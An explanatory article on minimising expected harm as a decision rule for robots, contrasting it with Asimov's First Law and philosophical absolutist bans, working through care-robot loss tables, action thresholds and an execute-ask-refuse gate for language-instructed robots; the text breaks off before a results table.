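# Minimising Expected Harm: A Decision Rule for Robots That Must Act Under Uncertainty

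## What minimising expected harm means for a robot

Minimising expected harm is a decision rule for robots that work near people. At each choice, the robot lists its possible actions, including doing nothing, estimates how much harm each would cause on average given the information it has, and takes the one with the lowest estimate. The familiar alternative is an absolute safety rule, such as "never hurt anyone", which forbids a kind of harmful act whatever the consequences of obeying.

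### Asimov's First Law

The best-known absolute safety rule for robots comes from fiction. The American science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov first set out his three laws of robotics together in "Runaround", a 1942 short story. Under the First Law, a robot "may not injure a human being" and may not, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm". The Second Law requires robots to obey human orders and the Third requires them to protect their own existence, but both give way to the First.

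We can call these the injury clause and the inaction clause, and a robot can easily break one without breaking the other. HRI Podcast's *The Laws Of Robotics* (2021), an episode of a series on human-robot interaction, begins its account of action and inaction with a child standing on a bridge. A robot would break the injury clause by pushing the child off. If it instead watched the child climb over the railing when it had an arm free to stop the climb, it would injure nobody but still break the inaction clause.

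Asimov wrote in his autobiography that the inaction clause came from a satirical couplet by the Victorian poet Arthur Hugh Clough, in which the commandment against killing carries no duty to work at keeping anyone alive. In Asimov's later story "Little Lost Robot", human workers are exposed to small doses of radiation that are harmless if they leave in time. The robots beside them keep rushing in to rescue them and are destroyed by the radiation, so the engineers delete the inaction clause. Without the clause, a robot could drop a heavy weight above someone's head, knowing that it could catch the weight, and then not catch it.

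In that story, the inaction clause makes a robot attempt a rescue whenever harm is possible, however unlikely. Without the clause, the robot is free to let people come to harm by doing nothing. A rule that weighs harms by their probability is meant to keep the clause's protection for people without requiring a rescue for every remote risk.

### The terms

Decision theory, the study of how to choose when the results are uncertain, supplies most of the vocabulary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the terms with the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella. The two actions are taking the umbrella and leaving it at home. The two states of the world are rain and no rain, and the person choosing has no control over which one holds. An outcome is the result of an action in a given state, such as being dry but encumbered, or being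 wet.

A robot also needs two numbers. The first is the probability of each state, given the robot's evidence. This number describes the robot's information, so it can change from one camera frame to the next while the world stays the same. A man in a corridor is either falling or not, and "a probability of 0.2 that he is falling" means that about one in five of the moments that look like this one to the robot turns out to be a fall.

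Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that a single interaction with an AI system usually has a low chance of causing harm, while the chance that some interaction causes harm during a year can be much higher. A robot deciding how to move its arms in the next half-second needs the probability of harming the person near it now. The yearly probability matters to whoever decides whether the robot should be in the building.

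The other number is severity, which is how bad an outcome is for the people it affects. It has to be a quantity, not just a ranking, because the robot must compare outcomes that have different probabilities. Someone can be quite sure that a fall is worse than a needless grab without knowing whether a one-in-five chance of the fall is worse than a certain grab. Gasiola and colleagues, writing about harms to legal rights such as privacy and free expression, think that a ranking is sometimes the best anyone can do. Bodily injury is probably easier to quantify, but still difficult.

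Expected harm combines the two. For each possible outcome of an action, multiply its severity by its probability; then add up the results:

expected harm of an action = sum over all states of (probability of the state, given the evidence) × (harm if the robot takes that action in that state)

Expected harm is an average. A 30 per cent chance of a harm of size 1,000 and a 70 per cent chance of no harm give an expected harm of 300, although the actual harm will be either 1,000 or zero. Gasiola and colleagues call this sum "expected risk" and treat it as the most straightforward reading of the EU AI Act, which defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. They also warn that multiplying the two can make an extreme harm look negligible if its probability is tiny.

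The null action means withholding action by stopping, refusing, holding position or switching off. It has its own expected harm, which may be large, so the rule weighs it like any other option, even though engineers often treat it as the safe choice.

The minimum-expected-harm rule is then short to state: choose the available action whose expected harm, given present information, is lowest.

### A robot that sees a possible fall

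Suppose a care robot is standing near someone who may be falling. Its sensors give a probability q that the person is falling. To keep the example simple, the robot can only catch the person or stand still, and the person is either falling or not. The numbers below are invented, and the harms are in arbitrary units.

| | Person is falling (probability q) | Person is not falling (probability 1 − q) |
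|---|---|---|
| Catch | 2 | 3 |
| Stand still | 30 | 0 |

Catching a falling person has a harm score of 2, because being seized by a machine hurts somewhat even when it prevents something worse. Grabbing a person who was only bending down scores 3, because an unneeded grab can injure them. Standing still scores 0 if nobody is falling and 30 if somebody is.

Suppose q is 0.2, so the person is probably fine. The expected harm of catching is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.8, and the expected harm of standing still is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 0 = 6. Under the minimum-expected-harm rule, the robot therefore catches.

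This may look odd, given that four times out of five the robot will grab somebody who was in no danger. Each of those people has a fair complaint. But across a hundred such moments the grabs add up to about 280 units of harm and standing still to about 600, all of it borne by the twenty people who hit the floor. (Whether those twenty should count for so much against the other eighty is a moral question, and the arithmetic has already assumed an answer to it.)

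The table also omits actions a real robot could take before committing its arms, such as calling out, moving closer, or taking another look. Each of these would add a row, with its own harms.

Robots that do roughly this job exist. CNA's *Singapore researchers develop world's first robotic chaperone to support seniors* describes the Data-driven Robotic Balance Assistant, which detects a loss of balance and supports the user before they fall. A team led by researchers from Nanyang Technological University developed it and was trialling it at a centre for older people in January 2026. The user straps into the device beforehand, so it never has to lunge across a room at a stranger, and a false alarm presumably does far less harm than the 3 units in the invented case. Design can change the numbers in the table as well as which row the robot chooses.

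### Two rules that resemble it

Maximising expected utility is the standard rule of rational choice in economics and philosophy. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is overall, counting both benefits and harms. If people cared only about harm, utility would be the negative of harm, and maximising expected utility would always pick the same action as minimising expected harm. The two rules can favour different actions when an action also does some good.

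One user in the Singapore trial, a 66-year-old man left half-paralysed by a stroke, now stands and dances in a Zumba class. A robot that minimised only the expected harm from falls over the next hour would keep him in his chair. Karen Wee, who directs the charity that runs the centre, told CNA that exercising only in a chair further weakens the leg muscles. The rule can count that harm if the robot forecasts far enough ahead. But the dancing is a benefit, so it gets no weight in a rule about harm unless someone decides to count its absence as a harm.

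Leaving out benefits is a real limitation, and lawmakers have faced the same problem. According to Gasiola and colleagues, regulators under the AI Act weigh a system's expected risk against the benefits of its purpose. For example, the Act bans systems that infer emotions at work but makes an exception for medical and safety uses. The main reason to leave benefits out of a robot's rule is caution. A robot that counts benefits can choose to hurt one person because many others would gain some convenience. A robot that counts only harms can't make that trade, although it can still trade one person's injury against another's.

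The other neighbouring rule minimises the probability of any harm, regardless of severity. It sounds almost identical to minimising expected harm, so designers could easily write it down by mistake. If each entry in the care robot's table is a harm that is sure to happen in that state, catching does some harm in both states, so its probability of harm is 1. Standing still does harm only if the person is falling, so its probability of harm is q. The robot therefore stands still unless the fall is completely certain. Even at q = 0.99, it would accept a near-certain broken hip to avoid a certain bruise, although the expected harm is 29.7 for standing still and 2.01 for catching.

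### From four questions to working robots

An early attempt to turn the First Law into something a program could follow came from two computer scientists at the University of Washington, Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*. Their examples were humbler than Asimov's. A construction robot fills a pothole as instructed and leaves its steamroller in the middle of a busy highway. A software agent, told to free up disk space, deletes irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up. In both cases the machine did what it was told. Weld and Etzioni asked four questions:

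1. How should one formalise the rich but informal notion of harm?
2. How can an agent avoid harmful actions without an impossible amount of computation?
3. How should it resolve a conflict between its goals and the need to avoid harm?
4. When should it prevent a human from harming herself?

They chose fixed constraints, some of which outrank a human order, rather than minimising expected harm. They had considered giving the agent a numerical measure of how good each state of the world is, but worried that in the worst case it would have to examine every possible plan to find the best one. They also assumed, as planning research of the time commonly did, that the agent has complete and correct information and that its actions have entirely predictable effects. Under those assumptions every probability is 0 or 1, so there is nothing to average over.

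The inaction clause gave them the most trouble. They called an agent "vigilant" if it stops people from harming themselves, and noted that computers already had a primitive form of vigilance in the message asking users to confirm that they want to delete everything. But they thought any formal version of the clause would be "fraught with difficulties" in a complex world where the agent has incomplete information. An agent might turn down useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers it might be able to prevent.

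Minimising expected harm helps with some of these questions. The robot compares the expected harm of stepping in with that of staying out, so the fourth question no longer needs a special principle. An unlikely danger is no longer the only thing the robot considers, because its small probability reduces its share of the total. The first question remains, since somebody still has to decide what counts as harm and put numbers on it.

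Twenty years later Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England in Bristol, and two colleagues built a robot with a rule much closer to the one discussed here. In *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (Robohub, 2014), Winfield says the robot carried a simulation of itself and its surroundings, which it used to predict the outcome of each possible action, including standing still. If the human was equally safe whatever the robot did, the robot protected itself. Otherwise it took the action with the "least unsafe" outcome for the human, even if that meant a collision. Winfield linked the rule to both clauses of the First Law, because the robot avoids hitting people but may hit someone to keep them out of a hole.

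The team tested it on a robot-football pitch with a virtual hole and a second robot standing in for the human. The rescuer headed off the stand-in every time. Then the team added a second stand-in, also moving towards the hole, and wrote no rule for choosing between the two, partly because Winfield thought such a rule was a matter for ethicists. In 33 runs, the rescuer saved one stand-in 16 times and both 3 times. In the other 14 it saved neither, although it had time to reach one. In the videos, it started towards one stand-in, detected the other, changed course and arrived too late for both.

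Winfield's rule, as printed, does not include probabilities. The robot compares predicted outcomes, so it minimises predicted harm, which is the same as minimising expected harm only when the predictions are certain. The robot's dithering is also a warning about implementing any rule of this kind. Changing course used up time that the stand-ins did not have, and the rule did not penalise it.

More recent work uses foundation models, large AI models trained on broad data, which can describe a scene and reason about it in words. In 2025 researchers used such methods to generate "robot constitutions", written rules of behaviour that software drafts from real-world data and then amends to add nuance. A constitution may tell a robot to avoid harm without making it calculate how much harm to expect. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) is closer to that calculation. It presents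 ASIMOV-2.0, a set of tests in text, images and video. The tests measure whether models can estimate the risk and severity of human injuries, the two numbers needed for a table like the care robot's, and whether they can respond to a potential accident before it happens. The researchers generated the test scenes because waiting for reports of accidents with real robots would have yielded little data and involved serious harm to people.

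## Why an absolute rule against harm fails when outcomes are uncertain

Under Asimov's First Law, the care robot has no permitted option. Catching hurts the person whether or not they are falling, so it breaks the injury clause. If the robot stands still, it has a 0.2 probability of letting the person fall, which would break the inaction clause. Calling out first does not help much, because a shout can startle a frail person, and the fall may happen while the robot waits for an answer. Any other action a designer adds to the table will also carry some chance of harm.

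Deleting the inaction clause, as the engineers did in "Little Lost Robot", gives the robot a permitted option, but that option is always to do nothing. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, a doctoral thesis defending absolute moral theories, notes that if doing nothing is always permissible and every other act has some risk of being wrong, an agent must always do nothing. A care robot that followed this rule would never try to catch a falling person, because the attempt might injure them.

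### When does the ban apply?

The problem is not special to robots. The philosopher Michael Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, examined moral theories that forbid some kind of act whatever the consequences. Suppose an act has a probability p of being of the forbidden kind. Huemer finds three natural views about when the ban applies:

- whenever p is greater than 0;
- only when p is exactly 1;
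- whenever p is greater than some threshold t between 0 and 1.

A ban on any action whose probability of harm, p, is greater than 0 forbids almost everything. Huemer's example is a duty to keep promises. Anything a person does today has a tiny chance of breaking a promise they made years ago and have forgotten. Likewise, a robot might scald someone by handing them a cup of tea, but if it leaves the cup on the counter, they might trip on the way to it.

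A rule that bans an act only when it is certain to cause harm (p = 1) forbids almost nothing, because sensors and forecasts never give certainty. The only act it would forbid the care robot is catching the person, so the robot would stand still when a fall is nearly certain. Minimising the probability of any harm led to the same result.

Criminal courts face the same choice. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime they did not commit. A court that required absolute certainty of guilt would never convict anyone. Whoever sets up a court with a lower standard knows that, over enough trials, it will almost certainly punish some innocent people.

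One way around this problem is to ban only intentional harm, on the theory that an agent can at least be sure of its own aims. Huemer replies that the uncertainty returns when the agent has to harm someone who may or may not be innocent. The narrower ban also doesn't help the care robot choose between catching and standing still, because the robot intends no harm either way and so the ban permits both.

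### Choosing a threshold

The remaining option is to set a threshold for acceptable risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the example of permitting an action only if its probability of killing an innocent person is below 0.1 per cent. Engineers often work to numerical limits of this kind. The obvious objection is that the number is arbitrary, with no clear reason to choose it over 0.2 or 0.01 per cent.

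Speed limits are also arbitrary but useful, though nobody thinks that driving at 31 miles per hour is a different kind of act from driving at 29. The absolutist does treat risks on either side of the threshold as different in kind, and so has to explain why a large enough benefit can justify a risk of 0.09 per cent when no benefit, not even saving a city, can justify 0.11 per cent.

Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, applies a principle called stochastic dominance to uncertain duties. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Choosing a dominated option is very hard to defend. Tarsney imagines someone who may have promised to help a friend paint her house, but would rather go to a ball game. Keeping a promise counts as better than any outing, and breaking one as worse than any.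 If the probability that the promise was made is at least 50 per cent, painting dominates. At 49 per cent, painting no longer dominates, because the game has a 51 per cent chance of being an enjoyable and blameless afternoon, while painting has only a 49 per cent chance of being at least that good.

The threshold is therefore 0.5, without anyone having to choose it. This is much too high for serious harms. Tarsney concedes that a judge should worry about a 49 per cent chance of punishing an innocent person, and treats the result as a minimum standard of caution that other principles might tighten.

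Lee-Stronach would set the threshold at the level that, followed as a policy, produces the highest expected moral value, given the stakes, the quality of the information and the time available. This is a sensible way to set a safety limit. It also means an expected-value calculation decides where the "absolute" ban begins.

Even a well-justified threshold can leave the care robot with no permitted option. With t at 0.1 per cent, catching (certain to do some harm) and standing still (20 per cent) are both far over the limit. Lee-Stronach proves that any ban of this type can forbid the best available act if it depends only on the act itself and not on the alternatives. A ban that forbids an act for being risky, though not certain to do wrong, still forbids it when every alternative is at least as bad in every possible state and worse in some. In Lee-Stronach's example, a doctor may never give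 a particular dangerous drug, and the only other drug is sure to kill the patient.

The solution is to make the ban comparative, so that it forbids an act only when a better one is available. Lee-Stronach argues that Kant, Anscombe and the libertarian Robert Nozick, the usual examples of absolutists, can all be read this way. That may be right, but if the ban compares acts by their expected harm, it is equivalent to the minimum-expected-harm rule.

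### Permitted separately, forbidden together

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006) raise the best-known objection to thresholds in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. In their example, two skiers are heading down a mountain on different paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills a different group of ten people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. The marksman's moral theory requires killing deliberate attackers in defence of others but absolutely forbids killing anyone who threatens others by accident, and the marksman cannot tell whether either skier is acting deliberately.

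Suppose each skier has a probability p of being innocent, independently of the other. The probability that at least one is innocent is 2p − p², which can be above t even when p is below it. In that case, the marksman may shoot the first skier, and may shoot the second, but may not shoot both.

A robot would meet this problem within minutes. Suppose the limit t is 0.1 per cent, and each time the robot helps someone out of a chair, there is an independent 0.05 per cent chance of injury. One lift is well within the limit, and two are just within it, with a combined risk of 0.099975 per cent. A third raises the risk to about 0.15 per cent, which exceeds the limit, although the third lift is no different from the first. Over 200 lifts, the chance of injuring somebody is about 9.5 per cent.

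One reply is to give the robot a risk budget, so that each lift is permissible only if the running total stays below t. Whether one act is permissible does sometimes depend on another. Huemer describes a bomb that a technician can defuse by cutting either the red wire or the blue wire, but that explodes if the technician cuts both. The lifts do not interact as the wires do, yet a robot with a budget would help two residents out of their chairs and then refuse the third. It is also unclear whose lifts count. If the total includes other robots' lifts, a lift in Leeds could use up the allowance of a robot in Osaka. If it doesn't, residents get different treatment depending on which robot comes. Huemer finds the same problem with juries, where the proof needed to convict would depend on how many earlier trials the jurors had sat through.

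Patrick Hawley, another defender of absolutism, proposed discarding every option whose risk of harm is over the threshold and then choosing the best of the rest. Lee-Stronach answers with a case in which thirty patients need treatment. Each has a 90 per cent chance of responding to drug A and a 10 per cent chance of responding to drug B, and the wrong drug does harm. Giving everyone drug A has about a 96 per cent chance of harming at least one patient, and any other combination is riskier. If the threshold is 95 per cent, Hawley's rule discards every option, even giving everyone drug A, which any decent doctor would choose.

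Tarsney replies that the threshold applies to each choice separately and never to a combination, so if each shot is permissible, both are. But Jackson and Smith also imagined a marksman good enough to hit both skiers with one bullet. Tarsney says that this marksman still makes two choices and merely carries them out with one movement. If the only possible shot hits both skiers or neither, however, there is a single choice, which is over the threshold, and the marksman must let twenty people die. So the marksman may kill both skiers with one bullet only if he could have shot them separately, which Tarsney admits is a real drawback.

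The number of choices a robot makes depends on how its controller is designed. Suppose a catch takes two seconds and carries a 1 per cent risk of injury, ten times the limit for a single choice. If the controller makes a new plan ten times a second, the catch becomes twenty choices with a risk of about 0.05 per cent each, all within the limit. A designer could therefore meet almost any per-choice limit by making the robot plan more often.

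Tarsney also gives what may be the hardest argument for an absolutist to answer. Suppose someone runs a 1 per cent risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten others for certain. If that is permissible, then presumably a thousand people may each do it, with different potential victims. One person may then do it a thousand times, over a lifetime or in one afternoon, or press a master button that has the same effect as a thousand separate ones. The separate buttons can then be removed, leaving a single act with about a 99.996 per cent chance of killing at least one innocent person. In the last version, the risks are linked so that exactly ten innocent people will die, and the person at the button knows their names.

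That person would now knowingly kill ten innocent people to save 10,000, which an absolute ban forbids. An absolutist has to object to one of the steps, though each looks small. Tarsney thinks the least implausible one to object to is the removal of the separate buttons.

### A threshold for each person

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch answered Jackson and Smith by applying the threshold to each person separately. As Lee-Stronach explains their view, rights belong to individuals. Each skier has a right against too high a risk of wrongful death, but the two skiers together are not a third person whose rights the marksman violates by shooting both. The view also allows for courts, which are almost certain to punish some innocent people every year but expose any given person to very little risk.

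This solves the original case but has strange results when many people are at risk. Suppose t is 0.1 per cent and the robot's operator can expose either one person to a risk of 0.11 per cent or 1,000 people to independent risks of 0.09 per cent each. The rule forbids the first option but permits the second, although the second has about a 59 per cent chance of harming at least one person. Huemer's example is more extreme. With a threshold of 10 per cent, a soldier may not shoot one man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being a civilian, but may destroy a city chosen at random from ten, because nobody's risk exceeds 10 per cent.

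The view also fails when one person faces the risks repeatedly. Huemer acknowledges that this is rarer in ordinary life than spreading risks over many people, but it is routine in a care home, where the same robot helps the same resident out of a chair several times a day. If each lift carries a 0.05 per cent risk, the resident's cumulative risk passes 0.1 per cent on the third lift.

### Absolutism with numbers

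Other defenders try to derive absolute bans from expected utility theory. Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) do this with the orthodox theory in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the method is to cap the value of good consequences. Saving lives might be worth at most 100 units, however many are saved, while killing an innocent person is worth −1,000. No number of rescues can then justify an act that is certain to kill an innocent person. But a 10 per cent risk of killing one has an expected value of −100, so a big enough rescue can justify any risk below 10 per cent.

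This approach avoids both a total ban on risk and a sudden jump at a threshold, but it doesn't solve the problem of the two skiers. Suppose that saving n lives is worth 100 × n/(n + 10) (an invented formula), and that each skier has a 4 per cent chance of being innocent. Shooting one skier saves ten people, which is worth 50, and the expected harm is 40. Shooting both saves twenty people, which is worth only about 67, and the expected harm is 80. So each shot is permissible alone, but shooting both is not. Lee-Stronach accepts that the approach needs a principled account of whether to evaluate single acts or whole sequences. The ceiling also has the odd moral consequence that the tenth person saved counts for much less than the first.

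Lee-Stronach's thesis develops a different model, in which some considerations have lexical priority over others. This means comparing options on the most important consideration first and using the rest only to break ties. In the thesis's example, an official deciding whether to raise the speed limit for self-driving cars believes that no amount of passenger satisfaction could justify a pedestrian's death. If a death scores minus infinity, every option with any chance of a death also scores minus infinity, so the official can't distinguish a fairly safe option from a reckless one. Lee-Stronach therefore uses finite scores for safety and a separate score for satisfaction.

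Suppose that raising the limit has a 0.001 probability of a safety loss of 1,000, and keeping it has a 0.45 probability of a loss of 2. The expected losses are 1 and 0.9, so the official keeps the limit, however great passenger satisfaction would be otherwise. To avoid such results, Lee-Stronach lets the official ignore any state that is sufficiently less likely than another, for example one with odds worse than 1 to 99. Ignoring the 0.001 probability reduces the expected loss from raising the limit to zero, so the official raises it.

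Many defences of absolutism handle risk by letting agents ignore small enough chances of violating a duty. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) lists eight such works, published between 1989 and 2018. Ignoring small chances may be reasonable for a person making an occasional decision. But in the speed-limit case, all the expected harm from raising the limit came from the chance that the official ignored. A robot that makes 10,000 movements a week and ignores every injury risk below 1 in 1,000 could be ignoring risks that add up to nearly ten expected injuries a week.

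### A right not to be put at risk

An absolute rule can also take the form of a right not to be exposed to a risk of harm without one's consent. But making toast exposes the neighbours to a very small risk of dying in a fire. Such a right would rule out nearly all ordinary activity, which philosophers call the problem of paralysis. David McCarthy accepts that making toast infringes the neighbours' rights, but says that good enough reasons can outweigh a right. However, the reasons for making toast are not very good, and a right that they can outweigh seems hardly worth having.

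Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, shows that limiting the right against risk imposition to high risks does not help either. Suppose the right covers only risks above 1 in 500,000. A man loads one chamber of one revolver, mixes it in with 99,999 empty ones, picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder and fires at a sleeping stranger. With six chambers per revolver, the risk of death is 1 in 600,000. The right would not cover this risk, yet a bystander could rightly use force to stop him.

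Smith proposes measuring risk by normalcy as well as by probability. An outcome is abnormal to the extent that it would need a special explanation beyond the action itself. If a neighbour died because someone made toast, people would ask how it happened, and the answer would involve faulty wiring or a gas leak. If the stranger died, nobody would need to ask, however many revolvers there were, because the bullet had to be in some chamber. On Smith's view, people have a right not to be exposed by others to harm that would be a normal result of the action.

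The proposal handles risks spread across many people well. Suppose a factory owner dumps a chemical in a river, giving each of a million people downstream an independent one-in-a-million chance of harm. The chance that somebody is harmed is about 63 per cent. If harm to somebody would be a normal result, then there must be some particular person for whom harm would be a normal result, and the owner infringes that person's right.

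But if the river has a high fence and penalties for trespassing, any injury would need a special explanation, such as how the victim got past the fence. The dumping may then infringe nobody's rights, even if the overall chance of harm is still 63 per cent. Smith accepts this result, but allows that considerations other than rights might count against the dumping. A safety engineer probably shouldn't accept it so readily.

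Normalcy does capture a real difference between a freak mechanical failure and a mistake that the designers knew the robot would keep making. At q = 0.2, the robot grabs someone who was not falling in four out of five catches, and none of those grabs needs a special explanation. The right would therefore count heavily against catching. It covers only the risks that an agent imposes, so it does not protect the person whom the robot leaves to fall.

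### From a ban to a weight

Huemer proposes giving up infinite weights. If the certainty of doing something forbidden counts against an act with a finite weight W, then a probability p of doing it counts with weight p × W. W can be made so large that justice and individual rights are outweighed only in extreme circumstances.

This is a good argument against zero tolerance of risk, but it falls well short of showing that robots should minimise expected harm, because the weights need not match the harms. A designer might think that an injury the robot inflicts is ten times as bad as an equal injury it fails to prevent. At q = 0.2, the weighted score for catching would then rise from 2.8 to 28, while the score for standing still would stay at 6. Multiplying weights by probabilities, as Huemer recommends, would now lead the robot to stand still.

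The argument also doesn't show that averages are the right way to compare risks. Lee-Stronach mentions maximin, a rule that chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is a harm of 3 for catching and 30 for standing still, so a maximin robot would catch even if q were one in a million. That seems absurd, but for reasons unrelated to Huemer's paradox.

Some philosophers reject the whole approach because they think recklessly endangering a person can wrong them even if they come to no harm. The care robot's table leaves out this wrong, since it scores standing still as 0 whenever nobody falls. Sven Ove Hansson would also ask whether the social system that exposes people to the risk is fair to them. A designer can have good practical reasons for a fixed limit without believing that any harm has infinite weight. If the robot's probabilities are inaccurate enough, obeying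 the limit may do less harm than trusting the calculation.

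## How a robot computes the action with the least expected harm

Applying the minimum-expected-harm rule takes six steps:

1. List the available actions, including the null action.
2. List the states of the world that affect how much harm each action does.
3. Assign a loss, meaning a harm score, to each action in each state.
4. Work out the probability of each state from the evidence.
5. Calculate the expected harm of each action.
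6. Choose the action with the lowest figure.

Designers usually do the first three steps in advance, producing a loss matrix such as the care robot's table of 2, 3, 30 and 0. If they forget to list an action, the robot will never take it, however good it would have been. The robot repeats the last three steps whenever its sensors pick up something new. *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (2026) presents this way of choosing as the basic rule of decision theory.

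Step 4 uses Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose 4 per cent of moments like this one are the start of a fall, and the camera detects a sudden lurch. Lurches occur in 90 per cent of falls, but also in 15 per cent of moments when someone is only bending or turning. Out of 1,000 moments, 40 are falls, and 36 of those include a lurch. The other 960 are harmless, and 144 of those include a lurch. So 36 of the 180 lurches are falls, which gives the q of 0.2 used so far.

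The lurch changes what the robot does. At q = 0.04, the expected harm is 2.96 for catching and 1.2 for standing still, so the robot stands still. At q = 0.2, it catches, as before.

Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, shows that when an agent acts once on each observation, choosing the best action for each one also gives the best average over all of them. A robot meant to do little harm overall can therefore treat each moment separately. It needs only the probabilities of the states from the observation, and it gains nothing by choosing at random. The proof assumes that the probabilities are right and that one choice doesn't affect the next.

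### The action threshold

With only two actions and two states, the designer can do the sums once and store a single number. The expected harm of catching is 2q + 3(1 − q), or 3 − q. The expected harm of standing still is 30q. Catching is better when

3 − q < 30q, so when q > 3/31, or about 9.7 per cent.

The general formula for the care robot's action threshold uses two differences from the table. If the person is not falling, catching does 3 units more harm than standing still. If the person is falling, catching does 28 units less. The threshold is the first difference divided by the sum of the two, 3/(3 + 28). Multiplying every loss by ten leaves the threshold unchanged, so the designer has to decide how the harms compare but not what one unit of harm is.

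Changing a single loss can move the threshold a long way:

| Change to the care robot's losses | Catch when q is above |
|---|---|
| None | 9.7% |
| A fall does twice the harm (60), because the person is frail | 4.9% |
| A fall does a third of the harm (10), because the floor is padded | 27.3% |
| A needless grab does half the harm (1.5), because the gripper is softer | 5.1% |
| Every injury from the robot's own grip counts tenfold | 75% |

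At q = 0.2, the robot would stand still on the padded floor and in the last row, and catch in the others. Mistakes close to the threshold matter little because the two actions have almost the same expected harm there. At q = 0.1, for instance, catching has an expected harm of 2.9 and standing still 3.0.

Medicine has used the same formula for decades. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two examples. Doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lesion in the lung. In *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023) reviewed attempts to find the threshold for treating tuberculosis. Calculations from the harms of the disease and the treatment put it at around 2 to 3 per cent, but most doctors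 said they would not treat a patient whose probability of disease was below 20 to 50 per cent.

The gap doesn't seem to come from ignorance of the facts. In one of the reviewed studies, 28 health professionals in Rwanda gave an intuitive threshold of 52.5 per cent, but the threshold calculated from their own estimates of the harms was 2.8 per cent, or 11.9 per cent with cost and regret included. De Rooij and colleagues suggest that clinicians give more weight to a death they cause by treating than to one they allow by not treating, much like the last row of the table above. It is debatable whether this is a bias or a moral view. Either way, a robot may be much more hesitant if its designer asks nurses when it should catch someone than if the designer asks them how bad each injury is and calculates the threshold from their answers.

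Doctors can also order a test, which replaces the single treatment threshold with two. The test can change the decision only if the probability of disease lies between them, because below the lower threshold even a positive result would not justify treatment, and above the upper one even a negative result would not justify withholding it. Even between the thresholds, the test may not be worth doing if it is costly or harmful.

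### Execute, ask or refuse

A robot can often ask a person instead of running a test. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, applies the rule to robots that take instructions in ordinary language. A language model turns each instruction into calls to the robot's skills, and CATWAY is a gate that decides first whether the robot should execute the instruction, ask about it or refuse. The instruction may be:

- clear, meaning feasible, permitted and open to only one reasonable reading;
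- ambiguous, such as "Put a bolt in tray 1" when there are three types of bolt;
- infeasible, because the robot lacks an object, location or ability that it needs;
- unsafe, because it breaks a safety rule or comes from someone with no authority to give it.

The loss matrix has three actions and four states:

| | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
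| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

These numbers are preferences about how strongly to avoid each error, not measurements of injury, and an operator can replace them. An unneeded question has a loss of 1, and refusing a clear instruction has a loss of 4. Asking about an unsafe instruction has a loss of 2 because the person may insist. Derner interprets this as 1 for the question plus a 1 in 20 chance that the robot then executes the instruction, which has a loss of 20.

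Suppose the robot has ruled out the two middle columns, so that the instruction is clear with probability p and unsafe with probability 1 − p. The expected losses are:

- execute: 20(1 − p)
- ask: p + 2(1 − p), or 2 − p
- refuse: 4p

Executing has lower expected harm than asking when 20 − 20p < 2 − p, which means p > 18/19, or about 94.7 per cent. Refusing has lower expected harm than asking when 4p < 2 − p, which means p < 2/5. The robot asks when p is between 40 and 94.7 per cent. When all four states are possible, it executes only if the probability of "clear" exceeds the sum of 5 times that of "ambiguous", 2 times that of "infeasible" and 18 times that of "unsafe".

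If an instruction is 90 per cent likely to be clear and 10 per cent likely to be unsafe, the expected loss is 2.0 for executing, 1.1 for asking and 3.6 for refusing, so the robot asks.

If nobody is there to answer, executing has an expected loss of 2.0 and refusing has one of 3.6, so the robot carries out an instruction that has a one in ten chance of being unsafe. Many people would find this alarming. The robot executes because the loss assigned to an unsafe execution is only five times the loss assigned to refusing a clear instruction. If the loss for an unsafe execution were above 36, the robot would refuse. An operator who sets the losses assuming that a colleague will be there to help should therefore check what the robot would do when nobody is, such as on a night shift.

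The opposite mistake is to assign no loss to refusing. If the whole bottom row were zero, refusing would have an expected loss of 0 at any p, while executing would have a positive expected loss unless p were exactly 1. The robot would therefore always refuse, even at p = 1, because CATWAY breaks ties between refusing and executing in favour of refusing.

Raising the harm assigned to an unsafe execution has a less drastic effect. Increasing it from 20 to 100 raises the threshold for executing from 18/19 to 98/99 and leaves the threshold for refusing at 2/5, so the robot asks more questions but doesn't refuse more often.

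### How CATWAY performed

CATWAY has the language model classify the instruction ten times and rate its ambiguity, infeasibility and risk from 0 to 1. A statistical model fitted on 432 labelled household instructions combines the answers into probabilities. How well such estimates match reality is a separate problem. Derner then tested the gate, without further changes, on 441 other household instructions, 181 instructions for a factory arm and an indoor delivery robot, and 198 from TRUST-NAV, a smart-home navigation benchmark by other researchers.

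The language models were small ones, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B, each with and without a short reasoning step. Three of the alternatives used the same models directly. The direct prompt told the model to answer with execute, ask or refuse. The cost-aware prompt also gave it the loss matrix. The unguarded agent simply wrote a plan, and Derner read the decision from the plan's first step. The mean losses per instruction were:

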